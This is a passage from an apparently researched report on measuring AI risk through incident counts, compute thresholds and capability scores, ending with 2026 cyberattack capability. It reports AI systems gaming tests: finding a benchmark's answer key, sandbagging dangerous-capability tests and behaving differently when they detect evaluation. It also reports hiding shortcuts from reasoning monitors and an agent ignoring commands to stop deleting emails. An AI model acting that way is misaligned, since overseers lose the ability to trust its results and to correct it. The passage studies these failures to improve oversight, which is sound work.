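They also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, or in 13 months out of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

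kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The collision reports contained five abrupt changes, but the AIID showed only two of them, so a regulator who followed the news would also have missed most of these changes.

Much of the mismatch between the AIID and the state's data may come from how few incidents the AIID contains. If the state received an average of 10 collision reports a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID included a random 6 percent of them, the expected correlation between the monthly counts would be only about 0.37. The AIID also had no incidents in 54 percent of the compared months. Those months were assigned to a phase that never occurred in the state's data, so the two sources could have agreed in at most 46 percent of months. The AIID also included self-driving incidents that the state's reports don't cover, some outside California and some involving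 Teslas with a human supervising.

The test therefore shows that the AIID cannot be used to track self-driving collisions month by month. It is weaker evidence about trends over several years. But few other subjects have much better coverage. The AIID's 148 new incidents from May to July range from scams to robots, and Atherton's ten categories averaged five incidents each per month.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of relying on a formula. They read the AIID's entries and picked out three events that marked changes in the risk: Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by 2022, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. Their choice is sensible, but it is weak evidence that expert panels work, because they had just analysed the collision reports.

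### Correcting for delay and exposure

The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the news, though a few very late reports raise that average a lot. The curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that half of the incidents reach the news within about 17 days, 59 percent within a month and 88 percent within a year.

Epidemiologists correct for such delays with nowcasting. If the AIID has two incidents from the past month, and 59 percent normally appear by then, the best estimate of the eventual total is 2 ÷ 0.59, or about 3.4. With numbers this small, one more reported incident would raise the estimate by half. The method also assumes that delays follow a stable pattern, and an editor's search through old news would disrupt that pattern. One incident added in mid-2026 was a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Nowcasting also can't account for events that nobody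 ever reports.

Correcting an incident count for exposure means dividing it by the amount of use. For self-driving cars, miles driven is an excellent measure of use. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) was almost flat while the cars drove much further, so incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that the incidents are due to more driving rather than worse driving. They may be right, but if there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least that strong about 27 percent of the time.

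Nobody records how many deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) people make, so Abraham and colleagues had to improvise a denominator. They used the number of stars that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. A star is a bookmark, so someone who never opens a program can count as much as someone who uses it to defraud hundreds of people.

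The AIID contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Since 2021 the median delay for these has been one day, compared with a median of 17 days for self-driving cars (whose average is 170 days). Deepfakes probably reach the news faster because their makers usually want people to see them, whereas the cause of a crash may emerge only in an investigation or a lawsuit. How much an incident count lags therefore depends on the kind of harm.

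After adjusting for stars and for public interest in deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that the risk rose to a new level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. Raw counts didn't surge until 2023. But the method found the earlier change using data up to 2025, so it couldn't have provided a warning in 2022.

The name for the new level was also partly a choice. The full set of phases gave "endemic mitigated", meaning that safeguards were containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues preferred "endemic unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the underlying risk. A government would respond very differently to the two labels.

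Such labels are in high demand. A post on the AIID's blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a study had found deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate the trends in harm and exposure separately, and then classify the risk by comparing them.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
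|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, they call the risk unclassifiable.

They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No single source had figures for how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, so they combined several.

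Mengesha and colleagues first estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all these users gives about 51,000 people a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. OpenAI had also graded its models' responses to difficult conversations of this kind. From those grades, the researchers estimated that 60 percent of responses were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

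The table sets their estimates beside what they found in the OECD's monitor.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an unsatisfactory response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
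| Share with an unsatisfactory response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of entries in the monitor grew nearly tenfold, but the estimated number of bad conversations rose by only two-thirds, and the estimated risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, but stress that this label can hide a large and growing amount of harm.

The improvement depends entirely on the last five months of 2025. If the share of unsatisfactory responses had stayed at 60 percent, 12 million conversations would have produced 7.2 million unsatisfactory responses. The figures behind the improvement come from OpenAI's grading of its own models, and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to every other company's chatbots. Nobody knows how many of the four million unsatisfactory responses led to an injury.

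To see how much such errors could matter, they drew many random values, assuming that each harm estimate might be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The trend was mitigating in 59 percent of the draws, unclassifiable in 32 percent and escalating in 10 percent. This result is fairly weak, even though the harm is one of the few on which a company has published data.

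Intentional harms are even harder to assess, because attackers don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues found that they could not classify deepfake scams, but Abraham and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, assigned a phase to deepfake incidents as a whole. The difference depends on whether GitHub stars are an adequate measure of exposure, and for fraud they probably aren't.

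### A ratio for insurers

Insurers want an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven, because they have to set a price for each customer's use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) builds a rough version for the most advanced AI systems. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents, lawsuits, OpenAI's enforcement figures, and Anthropic's enforcement figures. The enforcement figures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.77-fold and the usage index grew 19.26-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 3.77 ÷ 19.26, or about 20 percent of the 2023 level.

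Trout and colleagues recalculated the result 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and the ratio clearly fell in 44 of them. This shows that no single series produced the fall, but the main series could still share an error. If people had become 80 percent less likely to report an AI failure, perhaps because such failures no longer seemed newsworthy, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no gain in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AIID has grown.

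The trend also depends on the denominator. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91 percent. The only comparison within a single company divides OpenAI's enforcement actions by ChatGPT messages, and that ratio fell by 12.5 percent between 2024 and 2025. Enforcement actions are an odd measure of harm, though, because a company that gets better at catching abusers will record more of them.

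A fall in incidents per use may not mean a fall in risk, because the ratio counts every incident equally. Trout and colleagues point out that a typical bad case in 2022 was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, whereas by 2025 families were suing over deaths. If incidents per use fell by 80 percent but the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double. An insurer that looked only at the ratio would lower its premiums and might go bankrupt.

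### Dangers nobody thought to test for

Despite these faults, incident records show harm that has already happened, which compute and capability scores can't do. The AI Incident Database's stated reason for existing is that AI systems fail in unforeseen ways, and its recent entries include many such failures. Scammers in Florida reportedly sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of the animals and asked for money to pay a vet. An AI-generated image reportedly misled South Korean officials who were searching for an escaped wolf. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reportedly got in the way of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

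A tester could easily confirm that a model will draw a picture of a dog, but nobody would call the result dangerous without first thinking of a crime that uses such a picture.

Incidents also show who gets hurt. Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 incidents they studied arose from how people used generative AI and harmed someone other than the user. Testers who grade a model's answers usually check whether they are good for the user, so they can miss harm to other people.

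Reporting bias matters much less for this purpose. Estimating how common a scam is requires a fair sample, but one well-documented case is enough to show that the scam is possible. Developers can then add a test for it, and police can warn dog owners.

### Disasters that have not happened

This advantage disappears for a disaster that has never occurred, because its count is zero. A zero still contains some information, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p in every period. The chance of getting through n periods without one is:

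(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

One can then ask how high p could be before a clean record became surprising, with surprising meaning a chance below 5 percent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the answer is the value of p that makes p × n equal 3:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. It works best when n is at least about 30.

| Record without a disaster | Rate it still allows |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 in 10 years |
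| 300 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 1 million uses | 3 in a million uses |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Even if no AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that record is consistent with an average of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which means a 53 percent chance of at least one in any given year. This doesn't make such a rate likely, and there may be good reasons to believe the true rate is far lower, but those reasons have to come from other evidence.

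Counting uses instead of years gives a much larger sample, but a rate of three disasters per million conversations would still mean 3,000 in a billion.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. A bridge changes little in 30 years, but AI companies replace their best models every few months. If a model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, its clean record is no evidence that a successor that can will be safe.

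### When near misses help

Near misses are more common than disasters, so counting them gives regulators more to work with. Their value depends on how failures turn into harm, which Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express as:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity

In a near miss, a failure happens but something stops it from causing harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 100 dangerous prescribing errors a year and pharmacists catch 98 of them. The hospital then dismisses half its pharmacists, and those who remain catch 50. Near misses fall from 98 to 50, while errors that reach patients rise from 2 to 50. A regulator who counted only near misses would think the hospital had become safer.

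Near misses also have to share causes with the disaster in question. In April 2026, Waymo's robotaxis reportedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The same mistake could kill a road worker, so fewer such cases would be good evidence that the danger had fallen. The AIID also contains many court filings with quotations that a chatbot made up. Those filings are no better evidence of whether a model could help someone spread a deadly virus than sprained ankles were of the risk of an explosion at Texas City. The relevant near misses would be failed attempts to make such a virus, but people who try and fail don't report it.

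It is often unclear whether two failures share a cause. An AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a Meta safety researcher, despite her commands to stop. The incident could be an early form of a much worse loss of control, or an ordinary bug.

California's law requires developers to report some near misses. According to the National Law Review, the law counts as a critical safety incident a model deceiving its developer in a way that gets around the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Engineers would need the details of each case to judge whether it shared a cause with a more serious incident, but the state will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year.

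## What happens to each measure once rules depend on it

Compute, capability scores and incident counts would be imperfect measures of risk even if nobody wanted to change them. When a law bases duties on one of them, companies have a reason to change it, and the easiest way to do so may leave the risk unchanged.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

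| Form | What goes wrong | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is partly noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest | The model that comes first on a benchmark is probably a little worse than its score |
| Extremal | The measure moves outside the range in which people observed the relationship | A trend linking compute to test scores breaks down for models much larger than those behind it |
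| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect | Good answers tend to be long, so a developer trains a model to write longer ones, which are no better |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A company trains a model to fail a test for dangerous abilities |

The example of long answers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers train a model too hard against an imperfect measure of quality.

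The regressional form is unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some noise:

measure = goal + noise

If true ability and random error vary equally across models, a model that scores 10 points above average is typically only about 5 points better than average, and luck accounts for the rest. A regulator who knows how noisy the test is can allow for this. Adversarial errors, which come from people gaming the test, are much harder to allow for because they grow when someone benefits from them.

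*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which version applies depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. The usual example of harm is a story about colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more of them.

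A test for dangerous abilities could fail just as badly. If every model's score is a few points off, a regulator who approves the models with the lowest scores will still mostly approve safe ones. But if a few dangerous models can hide their abilities completely, they will get the lowest scores and the regulator will approve them.

### Staying below a compute threshold

A developer just below a compute threshold can keep improving its model in ways that add little to the official compute count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four kinds of such improvement and proposes an adjustment for each.

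| Source of the gain | Proposed adjustment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Using one model to help train another | Assume it saved up to 90 percent of the compute |
| Enlarging an existing model | Assume it saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute |
| Using more compute for each answer | Treat 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount as worth about 100 times the training compute |

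Under the second adjustment, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as one trained with 4 × 10²⁵, which would move it from below the EU's threshold to well above it.

These adjustments would make the count more realistic but less certain. A saving of 20 percent multiplies the count by 1.25, and a saving of 76 percent multiplies it by more than 4. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Some of the adjustments may already be out of date. Pistillo and Villalobos set the threshold for fine-tuning at 15 percent because performance improved by about 2 percent at roughly that level. The extra training that made OpenAI's o1 much more capable probably used less than 10 percent of the original compute, so the 15 percent rule would not have counted it.

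Developers also use all of these methods to save money or build better products, so a regulator who finds a capable model just below the threshold usually can't tell whether its developer was avoiding the law or doing good engineering.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that companies may find creative ways to understate their compute, since no standard exists for measuring it. They might also outsource part of the work or move it to a country with weaker rules. Some researchers therefore want regulators to monitor training runs below the threshold too.

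Audits are the natural countermeasure, and cloud companies' billing records are a good place to start. But each company's records cover only its customers' use of its own machines, so an auditor who sees one provider's bills will miss training on a developer's private chips and may miss a run divided among several providers.

Electricity use offers another check. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, and such a steady load is hard to hide. But a climate simulation can produce a similar load, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms.

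The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters were built for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a developer who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The fastest schedule would therefore take five and a half years. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold, even at Barnett's lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year.

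Even a perfect audit would confirm only how many operations a developer used for training. Regulators could also monitor how companies run their models afterwards. In a separate study, Ansari found that 15 of 20 methods for monitoring or enforcing rules at that stage already rely on technology in commercial use. But this holds only if the company cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state.

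### Getting the right score

Whether a company wants a high score on a capability test depends on who will use the score. High scores on programming tests attract customers, and high scores on hacking tests might too. But if a high hacking score triggers legal duties, the company has a reason to prefer a low one.

Training can make a capability score too high or too low. If test questions get into the training data, a model can score well without being much better at anything else. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that a developer could also train a model to underperform on a test for dangerous abilities without removing those abilities.

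Selective reporting can lower a model's published score without any change to the model. Suppose a model would average 50 percent on a hacking test, and luck typically moves each result by 3.5 points. If a company runs the test five times, with fresh tasks each time, and publishes only the lowest result, it will report about 46 percent on average. The model will usually pass if the legal limit is 48 percent.

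An even simpler way to stay below a limit is to test the model weakly. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent or 99 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort, depending on the setup. If a hacking test were as sensitive to setup and had a limit of 80 percent, a company could stay below the limit by using the weaker setup. It could publish the full results, describe its method accurately and still leave the public with the wrong idea of what the model can do.

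### Models that recognise a test

According to the 2022 study that gave the example of long answers, its models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but later models might become capable of it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

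Anthropic also found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16 percent of a test involving destructive coding, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Models' outputs don't always mention this recognition, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

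The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more likely to misbehave when it was less likely to mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in which stated awareness had little effect, but it also cites a finding that Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, refused more requests when it said it was being tested.

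A model's silence about being tested offers little reassurance either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learned about safety tests during training may behave more safely in those tests without mentioning them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented example to show how much this could matter. A model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, below a limit of 10 percent. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 points, the model schemes in 25 percent of cases in ordinary use. Repeating the test a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the test rate but would not help estimate the rate in ordinary use.

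When rules depend on tests of dangerous abilities, high scores remain more reliable than low ones. Breaking into a simulated network shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, have been poorly set up for the test, or have deliberately underperformed.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether the model has noticed that it is being tested or found a way to score well without doing the task properly. This evidence is useful only while nobody trains the model to make its reasoning look better.

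*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and produced no model Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

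Anyone who judged the problem by how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It is a case of causal Goodhart, because training changed the words without removing the behaviour they used to reveal.

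### Tests that the developer never sees

Undisclosed tests run by outsiders would block most of the ways companies can manipulate their scores, because a developer can't deliberately train on questions it has never seen or hide a bad result that somebody else holds.

But outside testers need good access to the model, which developers have been reluctant to give. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company may also be able to read the test questions, so testers need either a way to keep them private or a steady supply of new ones. Keeping a test secret also prevents other experts from checking whether it is any good.

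Hiding the questions from the developer also does not stop the model from detecting a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. That was probably the right decision, but it left the public without an independent result.

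Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest giving a model the same tasks under test-like and ordinary conditions and reporting the difference. Testers have to report the two results separately because an average can hide that difference. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use averages 50 percent, the same as one that behaves well half the time in both. The method also requires an ordinary version of each task, which some tasks, such as elaborate scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, don't have.

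### What companies leave out of their filings

Companies can keep incident counts low by defining incidents narrowly, or by reporting them late or not at all. *Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026, gives some idea of how much companies leave out. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements.

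The researchers compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The table shows whether those filings disclosed the incident's type of risk.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
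| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

This standard is generous because a company could meet it with a general warning. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The filings of Alphabet, Google's owner, count as covering that incident because they included a warning about the same type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but the filings included no warning about that type of risk.

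Much of the gap comes from the definition of a reportable risk. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Harms to society rarely cost the company money, so investors may not need to know about them. The researchers don't treat the omissions as violations of the law.

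Late notice was uncommon, mostly because companies that had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident did so by the next filing in only 9 percent of cases. Companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7 percent. The true share is probably lower, because the incidents came from public databases, which miss many events that nobody reported. These filings are meant to inform investors, so they are an imperfect guide to how companies would respond to a law on incident reporting.

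The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but the number of such incidents hardly changed, at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. The share fell because many more incidents matched a risk that companies had disclosed.

Some of the new warnings may be boilerplate. When a company had already disclosed the right type of risk, it left the passage unchanged or made only unspecific edits after 88 percent of incidents. Similarly, companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include warnings regardless of their exposure. But in 89 of the 94 cases that the researchers checked, the AI warning did describe the kind of harm that occurred.

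### Making silence expensive

Mandatory reporting can replace investors' definition of an important risk with one based on harm to the public. Publishing the reports may also put pressure on companies to improve safety. Once US mining companies had to include safety records in their reports to investors, fewer injuries occurred in their mines. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems don't require publication, so they will create less of this pressure.

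A reporting deadline needs a clear starting point. If a 15-day limit ran from the day a company concluded that an event had to be reported, the company could take months to investigate and report the event without breaking the rule.

Penalties for hiding an incident work only if somebody is likely to discover it. Suppose a company would lose $5 million in business by reporting an incident, and would pay a $20 million fine if caught hiding it. If money is all it cares about, the company will stay silent unless the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. Protecting whistleblowers raises that chance, because employees often know about failures that leave no trace outside the company.

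Whistleblowers can't report what nobody inside has noticed, and a company can notice less by monitoring its products less, so regulators also need to require a minimum level of monitoring. They should punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Fear of the consequences was one reason staff at Texas City did not report everything.

### Falsifying a figure and satisfying a rule

Training compute is the hardest of the three measures to falsify. A large training run leaves bills and records of chip purchases and electricity use, many held by other companies, and a developer who invents a lower figure has to make those records agree with it. Incident counts are the easiest to falsify, because a company can leave an incident unreported. Capability scores fall in between, since outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model.

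A rule can fail even when every reported figure is true. An AI developer can truthfully report less compute, a lower danger score or fewer incidents while the risk stays the same or rises, whereas a power company that truthfully reports lower carbon dioxide emissions has done less to warm the planet.

A capability limit that developers test for themselves is probably the easiest rule to satisfy without reducing risk. Poor testing is cheaper than thorough testing, and it can make even the most dangerous model appear to be under the limit. A compute threshold is harder for the largest developers to avoid, because they would have to give up the scale that keeps them ahead of competitors. Narrow definitions can keep incidents out of an official count, but victims and journalists may still make them public.

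If competent outsiders rather than developers ran the capability tests, a fixed compute threshold might become the easiest rule to satisfy. As methods improve, developers can train equally dangerous models with less compute and stay below the threshold, without hiding anything or even trying to avoid the law.

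## Cyberattack risk in 2026 as seen by the three measures

AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, so cyberattacks are a good case for comparing the three measures. The table gives the date of each main event and the date outsiders could learn of it.

| Measure | What happened | When | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview | By April | An outside guess in spring |
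| Capability | Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small company network | April | April |
| Incidents | OpenAI's agents misbehaved in most of the 19 cases the company later published | May and June | By mid-October |
| Incidents | An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | September (the Australian government) |
| Capability | OpenAI could not rule out its highest level of cyber danger for its next model, Astra | August | August |
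| Incidents | AI-assisted cyberattacks began a marked rise | September | November 24 |
| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs | November 10–13 | December 1 |
| Incidents | Outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic, with no evidence of a cyberattack | November 11–17 | At once |

### What compute showed

Outsiders had to guess how much compute Anthropic used to train Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from the company's total supply of computing power that the figure was about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 100 times the EU's threshold and ten times California's. It is also roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would have predicted for a leading model in 2026, so a regulator who accepted the guess would have seen nothing unusual in the figure.

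Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details private. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. If he is right, Anthropic could have predicted much of the jump from its training plans, and so could a regulator with access to them.

Greenblatt's guess doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and November. Even exact compute figures for them would have been hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI used ten times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, its July model. On the science test in Denain's data, a tenfold increase went with about 12 extra points. On the UK's hardest simulated network, the success rate went from zero to 100 percent, and nobody could have known from the compute figures that a tenfold increase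 would be enough.

### The jump in April

Hacking scores were already rising quickly before Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These doubling times imply growth of 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. Newer models then beat the projections. Also in February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a notable jump in hacking ability.

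The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

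OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

General capability scores also rose, but the estimated change in their growth rate depends on which model is taken as the start of the faster trend. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure is based on two months of progress. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

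### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review published in June, found strong evidence of a jump in the ability to build exploits and much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws.

For exploits, Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

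Some people argued in the spring that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear only when researchers published harder tests, so a regulator who checked in April could reasonably have reached either conclusion.

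No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find software flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded in real software at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

This is weaker evidence of a leap than it looks, because people who search harder find more flaws. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to help organisations search their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The best evidence for this view comes from curl, a widely used program whose code had already been checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security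 researchers.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

Recorded serious flaws rose by 262 percent, but the flaws existed before anyone found them. Software makers found many of them in their own products and fixed them. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux's core software fixed more than a thousand flaws in October.

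Even the ability to build exploits is useful to defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so programmers waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some organisations found that Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms.

A capability score can't separate these uses from attacks. Epoch AI's cyber index includes a Microsoft benchmark in which models write rules for detecting intruders. A model that improved only at this task would score higher, and a regulator who read the index as a level of danger would conclude that the danger had grown.

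Whether attackers or defenders benefit more is therefore a separate judgement. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers do, at least for now. Companies can't yet trust AI to defend their networks without supervision, whereas a criminal loses little if an automated attack goes wrong.

### The UK's hardest network

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for its next model, Astra. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. After the model's release in September, the security company Irregular published its test results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

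The AI Security Institute's December result was much more worrying. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it planted none in the new one, Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The institute spent five months on the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time. But GPT-6.2 Astra got through in every run, and GPT-6 Astra got through in every run it completed. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for the older one, and cost less than half as much (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

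The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most of the test conditions, which greatly affect what the result shows. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can break in from outside, but better evidence about what it can do once inside. The network was also smaller than most companies', so it had fewer ways in but less to search.

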